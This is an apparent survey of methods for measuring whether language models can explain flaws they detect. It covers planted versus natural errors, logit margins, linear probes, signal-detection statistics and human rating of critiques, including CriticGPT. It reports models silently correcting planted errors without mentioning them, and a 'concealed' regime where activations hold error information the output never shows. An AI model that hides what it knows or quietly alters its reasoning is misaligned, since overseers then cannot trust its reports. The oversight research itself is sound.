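Labels for sound answers are the weakest part of this approach. Saunders and colleagues treated a summary as sound if the labeller wrote no critique of it, so a flawed summary was labelled sound whenever the labeller missed its flaws. Labellers working alone missed many flaws. With labels like these, a model that correctly explains an unnoticed flaw appears to have raised a false alarm.

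### Whether planted flaws can stand in for natural ones

Planted flaws are easier to obtain than natural ones, so it matters whether models respond to both in the same way. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* reports a large difference in one experiment. GPT-5 wrote the opening of a chain of reasoning for each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and MATH500, a set of 500 harder ones. The team told it to make an arithmetic error at the earliest plausible step, give no hint of it and stop. They put this opening at the start of another model's reasoning and let that model continue. They checked the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer separately.

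In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening adds three and four and gets six. A version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 continued from there and concluded that Janet makes $20. Its final answer added three and four correctly and gave $18, with no mention of the change.

Three R1 models of different sizes recovered silently like this in 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems, and corrected the error openly in their reasoning in fewer than 6%. On MATH500, they recovered silently in 41% to 59%. Without a planted error, the same models followed wrong reasoning with a right answer in at most 1.9% of problems.

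That comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the undisturbed reasoning contained no error to recover from. The R1 models recovered in about 7% to 11% of the GSM8K problems where their own reasoning reached a wrong conclusion. The rate for planted errors is still five to eleven times as high. The MATH500 counts are too small to add much evidence, since the largest R1 model recovered from a natural error in only one of 500 problems.

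The team considered two ways the models could have recovered without noticing the error. One was that they had memorised the answers to these public problems. To test this, the team had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers, names and settings, for example changing Janet's eggs to Carlos's oranges. The R1 models still recovered silently in 69% to 72% of cases, so memorised answers can't be the main cause.

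The other explanation was that the models ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again. To test this, the team hid the question so that the models had only the faulty reasoning to work from. The R1 models recovered in 41% to 67% of GSM8K cases. In another version, the final answer had to begin with "Based on my thinking above", and the models recovered in 32% to 63%.

The team concluded that the models detect the error internally. The controls make it unlikely that the models started again from the question, but a simpler explanation is still possible. With the question hidden, the reasoning about Janet still mentions the three eggs and the four eggs. A model that redoes each sum as it writes its final answer would get seven without noticing that an earlier line gave six. A study that counts every silent recovery as a detection may therefore overstate how much the model noticed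 but could not explain.

The two sets of errors also come from problems of different difficulty. Without a planted error, the R1 models answered 84% to 95% of the GSM8K problems correctly, so most planted errors were in problems that the model could solve. The natural errors came from problems that the model had got wrong. A better comparison would sample many attempts at each problem, keep the wrong attempts at problems the model usually solves, and plant errors in sound attempts at the same problems.

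Even so, the result is a good reason not to rely on planted errors alone. If silent recovery counts as detection, the same models would show a wide gap on planted errors and a much narrower one on errors they made themselves. Adding the single word "Wait" after a planted error also closes part of the gap. It cut silent recovery on GSM8K to between 22% and 31% for the R1 models, because they more often corrected the error in their reasoning.

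### A model's own answers and other models' answers

A model that understood a flaw in its own work might have avoided it, so its own answers may be a harder test than other models' answers. A model's own answers also matter most when a developer hopes to use its critiques to supervise it.

Zhao and colleagues compared how well each of six audio models judged its own reasoning and that of the other five. They scored the models on both flagging wrong steps and accepting sound ones. Two of the models, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, did better on their own reasoning, and the other four did worse. The deficit was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the best overall judges among the openly available models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model may accept the same bad assumptions when judging as it did when answering.

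This is plausible, but a strong model's errors may be harder for anyone to find. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models' summaries were harder to critique, whichever model wrote the critique. Suppose model A scores 60 at finding errors in its own answers and 70 on model B's, while B scores 50 on A's answers and 60 on its own. Both models score ten points lower on A's answers, so neither has any special difficulty or advantage with its own work. Looking at each model's scores separately would make A seem unusually bad at finding its own errors and B unusually good.

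To separate these effects, every model has to judge every model's answers. A model has a blind spot for its own errors if it scores lower on them than its general skill and the general difficulty of those answers would predict. A study of the discrimination–critique gap would also need to make this comparison for critiques. Zhao and colleagues measured only detection, so their results don't show whether a blind spot affects a model's explanations more or less than its judgements.

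Testing every model on the same set of answers from other models keeps differences in the flaws from being mistaken for differences in the gap. People also need to label that set only once. Testing models on their own answers requires new labels each time, and a strong model may produce few flawed answers.

The injected-error experiment falls between the two cases because GPT-5 wrote the errors, but they appeared inside the tested model's own reasoning. The experiment can test how a model treats text presented as its own, but not whether the blind spots that led to its real mistakes also keep it from detecting them.

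### Right answers with wrong reasoning

An answer can reach the right conclusion through a bad argument. If a study labels answers only by their final result, it counts a critic's correct objection to such an argument as a false alarm. With such labels, a model can also often judge an answer by solving the problem itself, without reading the argument. Flawed reasoning that ends in the right answer removes this shortcut. *C2-Faith* produces solutions of this type by changing one middle step and leaving the final answer as it was.

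Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce answers with known flaws. Each model had to answer a question correctly but give a false explanation, without hinting that it was false. An example in the instructions gives 4 as the answer to 2 + 2, "because adding two and two gives five". In a separate prompt, the same model then read the response and judged whether the response had a correct answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning.

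Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted the rate of agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.58, equivalent to a "yes" in 79% of cases. Individual models ranged from perfect agreement for GPT-4o to slightly below chance for GPT-5. When the answer and the reasoning were both wrong, the adjusted average rose to 0.79, so a right answer seems to make bad reasoning harder to recognise.

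A "no" in this test is hard to interpret because the model may have missed the flaw or may have failed to write flawed reasoning, and nobody checked which. The expected reply was also always "yes", so a model that agreed with everything would score perfectly. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure does not fully separate consistency from a habit of agreeing. Asking the same question about answers with sound reasoning would expose that habit.

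Mancoridis and Hitzig also tested correct answers with incomplete reasoning, and agreement was slightly below chance, at −0.08. The label itself may partly explain this. In their instructions' example, the model must pick the prime number from 9, 10, 11 and 12, and chooses 11 as the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. They call this reasoning incomplete because it doesn't rule out other divisors such as 5. But it rules out the other three options, which is enough to answer the question. A study that counts missing steps as flaws needs to define how much an argument must spell out.

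Using a model to plant flaws can also skew the test's mix of topics. Models refused to write the requested reasoning in 7.6% of the cases that reached that step, and Mancoridis and Hitzig excluded those cases. For example, GPT-5.2 refused to give a deliberately wrong explanation of how often a 56-year-old should exercise. If refusals are more common in medicine, the test will have too few medical flaws.

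### A mix that covers the weaknesses

No single source is good enough by itself, so a study should use several and report the gap for each. A workable set for one model could look like this:

| Answers | Flawed | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers from other models, each with a damaged copy | 200 | 200 |
| The model's own answers, labelled by people | 200 | 200 |
| Other models' answers, labelled by people | 200 | 200 |

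A model other than the one under test should write the planted flaws, and people should check every one. Some of the flawed answers in each row should reach the right conclusion. Where possible, the planted and natural flaws should come from the same questions, so that question difficulty doesn't explain the difference between them. If a task with an exact oracle is available, running it first is an easy way to find scoring mistakes.

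Half of the answers in the set are sound, because false alarms can change which model looks best. When Mittal and Arike showed judges a single step and the steps before it, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of the planted flaws and o4-mini caught 92.0%. But DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 29.6% of the original, sound steps, compared with 10.4% for o4-mini.

The sound answers also have to appear in the same form as the flawed ones. When the judges read whole solutions, they reported an error in 40% to 55% of those in which people had approved every step. A false-alarm rate measured on single steps would have poorly predicted how often the judges raised false alarms on whole solutions.

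With 200 sound answers and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the standard error is about two percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a rate of 10% from 30% but not from 12%. If the gap is similar for planted and natural flaws, later studies can use planted flaws to get larger samples with less effort. If the gaps differ, the one measured on the model's own natural flaws better indicates how much its critiques would help someone supervising it.

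## Measuring detection

Even with a set of answers whose flaws are known, researchers must decide what counts as detecting a flaw. A model may reply that an answer is flawed, assign that reply some probability without producing it, or have information about the flaw in its internal activations that never affects the reply. Researchers have used all three as measures of detection, and the size of the gap between detection and explanation depends heavily on which one they choose.

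### Five readings of "the model detects the flaw"

The table runs from the most visible reading to the least visible.

| Reading | How to get it | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Stated verdict | Ask for yes or no and take the reply | A user who asks will learn that the answer is flawed |
| Verdict after written reasoning | Let the model reason in text before it replies | The model can work out that the answer is flawed |
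| Logit margin | Subtract the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes" | The information reaches the output, even if the reply doesn't reflect it |
| Trained discriminator or preference model | Train a model on labelled flaws, or on people's choices between answers | A model can learn to predict the labels |
| Linear probe | Fit a weighted sum of the model's activations to labels | The activations contain information that predicts the labels |

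The gap is easiest to interpret when detection is measured by the model's stated verdict on whether an answer is flawed. If the model says it is but can't say why, the gap is visible without any theory of the model's internals. But a low detection score is weak evidence that the model failed to notice the flaws, because the reply also depends on how readily the model says "yes" and whether it follows the requested format.

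A model's written reasoning may already name the flaw, as it often did in *MMPCBench*. A correct verdict suggests that the model has trouble articulating the flaw only if its reasoning never names it.

For the logit margin, a researcher looks at the scores, called logits, that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. If m is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", the probability of "yes" relative to "no" is

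1/(1 + e^(−m)).

Saunders and colleagues used this detection score, which ranks answers exactly as the margin does. When the margin separates flawed from sound answers but the critiques don't explain the flaws, the model had the information when it replied but did not use it to explain them.

A trained discriminator's score may be due to the labels it learned from. Saunders and colleagues partly avoided this problem with joint training, in which each example where a labeller had found a flaw contained both the "Yes" and the critique. If a study compares a separately trained discriminator with an untrained critic, some of the gap will come from the difference in training. Preference models add another difficulty, because people may prefer an answer for its tone as well as its accuracy.

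A linear probe supports the weakest conclusion because it can find information that the model never uses. Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, its hidden state, and the probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers using weights fitted on labelled examples. The margin is also a weighted sum, but it uses the last layer and the model's own weights for "yes" and "no". In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations that predicted wrong answers, but removing it while the model reasoned raised accuracy by at most four points.

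The probe might also do part of the task itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes probes that recovered the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, even when the model gave a wrong sum. If the probes were doing the addition themselves, they should have succeeded in any layer where they could read the two numbers being added. They succeeded only in deeper layers, which suggests that the model had computed the correct sum.

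### A model that answered YES 1,200 times

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared several of these readings on the same judgements. They gave small open models the premises of a logical argument and a candidate conclusion, and asked for YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. YES therefore means the answer is sound, the reverse of the 2022 convention.

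The 600 arguments came from 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed by a single change in meaning, usually a negation.

Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES all 1,200 times. Its accuracy was exactly 50%, and it flagged none of the invalid conclusions. Reversing the order of the options in the prompt didn't change any of its answers.

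The margin was positive in every trial, but it was usually larger for valid conclusions, so the model ranked the conclusions well (AUC 0.887). But the model's threshold was in the wrong place, because the reply would switch to NO at a margin of zero and the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above that.

To correct this, the team fitted a new threshold on 29 of the structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The threshold was about 2.93, equivalent to a 95% probability of YES relative to NO. Counting anything below it as NO raised accuracy to 81.0%. A threshold at the median margin worked just as well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid.

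A short calculation shows that 81% is about the most a threshold could achieve here. Suppose the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow two bell curves of equal width, with means d standard deviations apart. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best threshold lies halfway between the means and gives an accuracy of Φ(d/2) on a balanced test. Combining the two gives

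best accuracy = Φ(z(AUC)/√2),

where z is the inverse of Φ. An AUC of 0.887 gives 80.4%, close to the observed figure.

The probe did better, with an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8% on structures it had not been trained on. Probes on the first few layers had AUCs of at most 0.60, but the AUC reached 0.95 by layer 16. The information therefore emerged as the model processed the argument, rather than being obvious from the individual words.

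Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as changing the threshold. The average margin moved very close to zero and accuracy rose to about 81%, while the AUC barely changed. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%. No single threshold on the original margin came close to that accuracy, so the reasoning must have improved the judgement itself.

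Larger models in the same family had different problems.

| Reading | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated verdict, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Reply restricted to YES or NO, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin with fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model appears worse than the 4B model only in its stated verdicts. In 113 of the 1,200 trials, its reply contained neither YES nor NO, and the team counted these as errors. A researcher who used the stated verdicts would conclude that detection gets worse with size, when the larger model was only less reliable at following the format.

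The threshold also needs refitting for each prompt, because the offset changed with the wording. The study covers only artificial logic problems and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so its figures are weak evidence of how well today's strongest models are calibrated.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's replies contain no information about which answers are flawed, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three possible explanations.

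| Regime | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What would recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | A new threshold |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | Access to the activations |
| Absent | low | low | Neither of these |

The 0.6B model was mostly miscalibrated on the logic problems. The probe's lead of 0.076 in AUC suggests that a little of the information was also concealed. The lead shrank to 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B.

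Concealment can be larger on other tasks. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares probes with output confidence on the half of the items where each model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models got 39% of these items wrong. The probes' median lead over output confidence was 0.18 or 0.30 in AUC, depending on the type of probe. A threshold can't correct these errors if the model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

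The discrimination–critique gap means something different in each regime. If the model is miscalibrated, its stated verdicts understate detection, and a fitted threshold corrects this. If the information is concealed, a gap between a probe and a critic may arise because the information never reaches the output, rather than because the model has trouble putting it into words. If the information is absent, the model has detected nothing to explain, so a bad critique isn't a failure of articulation.

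A result of "absent" means only that a particular probe found nothing. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fitted both linear probes and small neural networks to the activations of models judging their own mathematics solutions. With the best settings for each type, the neural networks' AUC was 0.054 to 0.156 higher. The team also trained the two types differently, which may account for some of the difference, but a linear probe can evidently miss information that another kind of probe finds.

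### How a default threshold hides or invents a gap

If the 0.6B model had written a correct critique for half of the invalid conclusions, and a random critique would never be correct, the model would have scored halfway between chance and a perfect score. The table puts detection on the same scale by showing each accuracy as a fraction of the distance from chance to a perfect score.

| Source of the detection score | Accuracy | Distance from chance | Gap |
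|---|---|---|---|
| Stated verdict | 50.0% | 0% | −50 points |
| Margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 62% | +12 points |
| Linear probe | 89.8% | 80% | +30 points |
| Verdict after reasoning | 90.2% | 80% | +30 points |

With the stated verdict, the model would appear to explain flaws far better than it detects them, but with any of the other readings it would appear to detect them better than it explains them. The critiques are the same in every row, so the default threshold has hidden a positive gap. A threshold that flags flaws too readily can produce a false one, as with Llama3-8B, which flagged nearly every solution in Zeng and colleagues' test.

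Default thresholds can also exaggerate how much a probe finds. Gulati and Wunder took three readings from a single judging pass: the YES or NO verdict, the probability of YES relative to NO, and the score of a neural-network probe. The table gives the AUC for each, and the last column gives the AUC for a classifier that used only seven surface features, including the solution's length, the number of digits and the size of the final answer.

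| Model and dataset | Verdict | Probability of YES | Probe | Surface features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.756 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.717 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.780 |

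For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the probe scores 0.276 higher than the verdict, but the probability of YES does as well as the probe. The gap is therefore not strong evidence of hidden knowledge, because the information was already in the output.

### Detection by cue instead of by flaw

The surface features in the last column predict flaws surprisingly well, and for Llama 3.1 they beat the model's own judgement on both datasets. A discriminator can use cues like these, or an author's style and habits, to predict that an answer is flawed. But a cue such as length is not itself the flaw, so the discriminator can be right without detecting anything a critique could explain. Better critiques would not close a gap that came from such cues.

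Villuri and colleagues found an extreme case when they had models write conclusions instead of judging them. For the 4B model, a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, while the probe's AUC was only 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so wrong answers looked different from right ones. A critic could point out that an answer is a fragment, but a high AUC here would not show that the discriminator had checked the logic.

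A text-only baseline, which is a simple classifier without access to the model's activations, measures how well superficial cues alone predict a flaw. The model computes its activations from the text, so a capable enough classifier could always match the probe by finding the flaw itself. The baseline should therefore use only features too shallow to reveal the flaw, such as length or word counts.

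Results from this control vary widely. On the logic problems, word overlap between the premises and the conclusion gave an AUC of 0.759, far below the probe's 0.964. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) studies errors by safety classifiers. Probes caught at least 21.6 percentage points more of the unsafe items those classifiers missed than baselines that used short sequences of words and characters. By contrast, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about three points or less over features of the prompt.

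A probe can also pick up more than surface features, even when those features predict errors well. When Gulati and Wunder removed the part of the activations that their seven features could linearly predict, the probe's AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.04. Another simple check is to report how strongly a detector's score correlates with length. In *LatentWeave* (2026), this correlation ranged from 0.07 for the correctness verifier to 0.34 for the completeness verifier.

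The candidate-only test is a control that removes the information needed to find the flaw. Villuri and colleagues hid the premises and trained a probe on the conclusion alone, which should give no indication of whether the conclusion follows. The probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the original premises and 0.828 with premises from a different argument.

The candidate-only probe's performance depended heavily on the type of edit. It reached an AUC of 0.933 on negated conclusions, which often sounded implausible by themselves. When the edit swapped roles, as in changing "the auditor informed the manager" to "the manager informed the auditor", both versions were plausible, and the probe's AUC fell to 0.592. The probe with the premises still had an AUC of 0.915 on these swaps. Most of the invalid conclusions were negations, so the overall AUC overstates the role of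 plausibility.

**Maze task with shuffled endpoints.** The team also built a task in which the candidate alone contains no information about whether it is true. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the candidate is a claimed endpoint. Each false candidate is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so true and false candidates have exactly the same distribution. The candidate-only AUC was 0.500.

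The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no sign of detection. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. A model could still reject a false endpoint because the endpoint lies in the wrong direction, but that is a flaw the model could state.

**Comparison within a question.** The difficulty of a question is another cue. Yuan and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B that predicted with an AUC of 0.95 whether a mathematics solution was wrong. But the average scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem were only 0.55 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed.

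When the team used the probe to choose among 12 solutions to each problem, accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. A probe with an AUC of 0.95 would therefore give a low D in the best-of-N procedure. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found a similar weakness for programs. Their predictors worked on a new benchmark largely by identifying problems the model tended to get wrong, and had limited ability to rank programs for the same problem.

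Agreement with the surrounding text can also be a cue. *PAIR* (2026) describes test cases where the continuation that best fitted a contaminated conversation was usually wrong. Probes on hidden states tracked how well a continuation fitted the conversation more than whether it was correct. Similarly, when a planted flaw contradicts the steps around it, a probe may detect the mismatch rather than the error.

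### Detecting an error and locating it

Recent probe studies give strong evidence that activations reveal whether an error is present, but much weaker evidence that they reveal where it is. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems in which an earlier answer was sometimes wrong, for example one too high, ten times too large or in the wrong unit.

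In all five model variants, a linear probe distinguished corrupted from clean problems with an AUC above 0.98. Probes trained on four types of error and tested on the fifth always had an AUC above 0.91, so they are unlikely to have relied on a cue specific to one type of error.

The same probes had AUCs of only 0.47 to 0.53 for predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong. This second result is less certain because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, which left few correct answers that an error could make wrong. The probes also detected only that some earlier answer was wrong. The team left identifying which one to future work.

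Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, directly tested whether probes can locate the step where a solution fails. They took wrong solutions from 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 and had the model continue from many points in each one. They defined the failing step as the one after which almost no continuation reached the right answer. These steps usually came late, so they compared the probes with a rule that always guessed a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length.

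The probe for detecting wrong solutions had an AUC of 0.81 on both the 4B and 8B models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier using features of the text. A probe trained to locate the failing step did not beat the length rule at placing it within two steps in any of ten runs on the 4B model. On the 8B model, the only probe tested did worse than the rule with every training seed.

The activations may still contain the location. The team estimated the failing step from 4 to 16 continuations at each tested point, so many of the labels may be wrong. Averaging several probes beat the length rule in one of two training set-ups, which suggests that the probes contained some information about location. The step after which a solution can't recover may also come later than the first mistake, which a critic would normally need to name.

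Locating errors is also harder than detecting them when models state their judgements in text. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the steps AI agents take, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases.

If a discriminator detects only that something is wrong, its lead over a critic doesn't mean that the critic fails to express something the model has found. A study can test whether the model also has information about where the flaw is by training a second probe to locate planted flaws and comparing it with a baseline that guesses from position alone. If the probe locates flaws that the critiques put in the wrong place, that is better evidence that the model has information it doesn't articulate.

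The timing of a probe also affects what it measures. Yuan and colleagues predicted wrong final answers from the activations after the first reasoning step with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier on the text of that step. If the first step contains no error, the probe is predicting a future failure, and there is no flaw in that step for a critique to identify.

### Choosing a discriminator and reporting its score

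The logit margin is the best default for measuring the gap. It comes from the same model that writes the critiques, gives a graded score, and needs no labels except to set a threshold. The other readings suit narrower questions:

- Use the stated verdict to measure what a user would learn by asking, and count replies in the wrong format separately.
- Use the verdict after reasoning if the critic can also reason before it writes.
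- Use a trained discriminator or preference model if developers would use one in practice, and train the critic on comparable data.
- Use a probe as an additional reading, and report its lead over both the margin and a text-only baseline.

Probes should also be tested on a new kind of question. When Gulati and Wunder trained probes on one mathematics dataset and tested them on the other, the AUC fell by between 0.04 and 0.27, and the model's own probability of YES did better in five of six comparisons. The models' numerical precision and the length limit changed along with the dataset, so the cause is unclear.

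The margin is easy to obtain when a provider reveals token probabilities. Gulati and Wunder found that using only the 20 most likely tokens, which are often all that commercial services return, changed the AUC by less than 0.0001. Storing the margin is better than storing the probability, because many probabilities round to 0 or 1 and create false ties. For some models, even the margin may be nearly binary. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports this for versions of Gemma and Llama, and uses their default verdicts because there was no useful threshold to tune.

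A study should report AUC together with the hit rate (the share of flawed answers that the detector flags) and the false-alarm rate. AUC alone would not reveal that the 0.6B model flagged nothing. A hit rate alone can be just as misleading. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked recommendations that came with accounts of how another system had verified them. Overall, the models caught at least 99% of the planted errors and named the right problem in 98% of those catches. But as the accounts grew more detailed, one model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%.

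When only yes/no verdicts are available, signal detection theory offers a way to separate the ability to tell answers apart from the tendency to say "flawed". With hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a detector tells flawed answers from sound ones, and a negative c means that the detector flags answers readily. A detector with 99% hits and 58% false alarms has a d′ of 2.1 and a c of −1.3. One with 85% hits and 15% false alarms also has a d′ of 2.1, but its c is 0. The two detectors are about equally sensitive, although their hit rates differ by 14 points.

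These formulas assume that scores for flawed and sound answers are equally spread out. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested this assumption with three models' confidence in their own answers and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. When the spreads are unequal, d′ changes with the threshold, so AUC is the safer measure whenever a graded score is available.

Even AUC can hide a difference at the thresholds that matter in practice. If reviewers check the most suspicious answers first, the share of errors they catch, averaged over every possible number of answers checked, is

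π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC,

where π is the share of flawed answers. Checking 80% of the answers therefore counts as much as checking 5%. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the probe had a slightly lower AUC than the probability of YES, but among the most suspicious 5% of answers it caught 40% of the errors, against 31%.

Researchers should use questions outside the test set to choose the threshold for the hit and false-alarm rates, and fix it before the test. They should also report both rates at the default threshold, so that readers can see how much of any change in the gap comes from moving the threshold. Publishing the score for every answer lets others calculate the rates at different thresholds, which they will need to do to compare detection and critiques at equal false-alarm rates.

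## Measuring articulation with human ratings

The most direct way to score a critique is to ask people whether it points out a real flaw. Saunders and colleagues asked hired labellers, using a form that is still a good starting point because it splits the judgement into small questions.

### The rating form

In order, the procedure is:

1. Each critique makes one point. If a critique objects to a date and a name, and only the date is wrong, a single yes or no can't record that.
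2. The critique is as specific as possible. In some rounds, the people writing example critiques also had to highlight text. For a missing fact they marked the source passage, and for an inaccurate or incoherent statement they marked the answer.
3. A rater judges whether the critique is valid and helpful.
4. If it is, the rater gives the flaw a severity of minor, medium, major or critical. Each level is meant to be about twice as severe as the one before.
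5. The rater marks whether the critique is "clearly helpful", meaning that it is unambiguously helpful and not nit-picking.
6. The rater says whether a better critique exists. If none of the model's critiques helped, the 2022 form asked whether any helpful critique was possible. If some did, it asked whether the labeller had a substantively different and better one.

The 2022 team used the fourth and fifth steps only in some rounds. Labellers rated 8 to 16 critiques of each answer together. This saves time because they read the passage once, but one person's misreading can affect every rating for that answer.

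The doubling in the severity scale matters when a study averages the ratings. One critic might find a critical flaw in one of four answers and nothing in the rest, while another finds a minor flaw in each. If the levels count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, both critics total four points. If they count as 1, 2, 4 and 8, as the labellers' instructions imply, the first critic totals eight and the second four.

A rater may reject every critique because the answer is sound or because the model missed the flaw. The last question distinguishes these two cases, and only the second could be a failure of articulation. With planted flaws, the researcher already knows which case applies.

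### Vague critiques that pass

The 2022 paper includes randomly chosen critiques with the labellers' verdicts. Eight of them concern the summary of coronavirus measures that wrongly describes a Navy ship's job. The labeller accepted the critique that identified this error, but also accepted "The response contains a lot of unnecessary information" and two paraphrases of it. None of the three identifies which information is unnecessary. Only three of the six accepted critiques point to a particular part of the summary.

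The labeller may have been right. The complaint is fair, because the summary ends with a sentence about hate crimes, which has little to do with measures against the virus. On the form, labellers had to judge only whether a critique was valid and helpful. For another answer, a labeller accepted "The answer could give more detail", which is very close to the kind of remark the team had told people not to write.

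A model could earn a high score on this form by calling every long summary too long and every short one too brief, which would make the discrimination–critique gap look smaller than it is. To prevent this, the form needs a separate question about how well the critique articulates the flaw, with full credit only for critiques that explain what is wrong and why.

Repeated critiques can also inflate the count of flaws a model has found and receive contradictory labels. For a summary of a woman's family, four critiques asked for her children's names in slightly different words, and the labeller accepted all four, so counting accepted critiques would count one flaw four times. For another summary, a labeller accepted a critique that the answer "could mention the Transitioners" but rejected one that it "should mention the Transitioners". Merging duplicates before anyone rates them avoids both problems.

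### Convincing critiques of sound answers

Saunders and colleagues warned that a misleading critique of a sound answer can look like a good critique of a flawed one. This is the central weakness of human rating. Both critiques may cite a detail, explain why it is wrong and suggest a correction. A rater who knows the subject well can check the claim, but critiques are most useful when the rater could not have judged the answer alone. Such a rater may accept both critiques, so the score reflects persuasiveness as much as accuracy.

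This makes one of OpenAI's later results hard to interpret. McAleese and colleagues used CriticGPT, a critic they trained in 2024, to review ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, other contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critiques probably exposed many real flaws, but some may have led the contractors to see flaws that weren't there. The comparison also favours the critiques because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

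Saunders and colleagues used their misleading summaries to separate the two effects. The writer of each misleading summary also recorded its intended flaw as a critique. Other labellers then looked for flaws in the summary, some with the help of eight model-written critiques. The writer then checked whether the labellers' critiques covered the recorded flaw and judged whether each critique was valid.

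In one example, the misleading summary said that Azerbaijan's interior ministry prevents offences by judges. The recorded flaw was that the source gives the ministry no authority over judges. An unassisted labeller complained that the summary left out some official duties but missed the recorded flaw. An assisted labeller adopted a model critique that described that flaw.

| Result | Without assistance | With assistance |
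|---|---|---|
| Labellers found the recorded flaw | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Critiques the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid critiques of other flaws, per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The ranges are one standard error either way, so the 18-point difference in the first row is about 2.5 standard errors if the two groups are independent. The share of valid critiques barely changed, but it would have fallen sharply if the model's critiques had mainly persuaded people of false flaws.

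However, assistance also increased the number of invalid critiques, because labellers wrote more critiques overall and the share that were invalid stayed about the same. Dividing the number of valid critiques by the share of critiques that were valid gives a total of about 0.85 critiques per summary without assistance and 1.35 with it. Of these, about 0.23 and 0.39 were invalid. Labellers with assistance also missed more than half of the recorded flaws.

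The check is limited because the writer assumed the recorded flaw was valid and judged the other critiques alone. The results also come from people working with a model, so they don't show how often the model's own critiques named the flaw. To measure that, the writer should compare the model's critiques directly with the recorded flaw. To measure the critic's false-alarm rate, the writer should also show raters critiques of sound answers, mixed in with the rest, without indicating which answers are sound.

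### CriticGPT and invented bugs

McAleese and colleagues also relied on recorded flaws. The contractors who inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They then rated four critiques of the same code on a scale of 1 to 7, without knowing who or what had written them.

| Question about the critique | 1 means | 7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Does it point out the recorded bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
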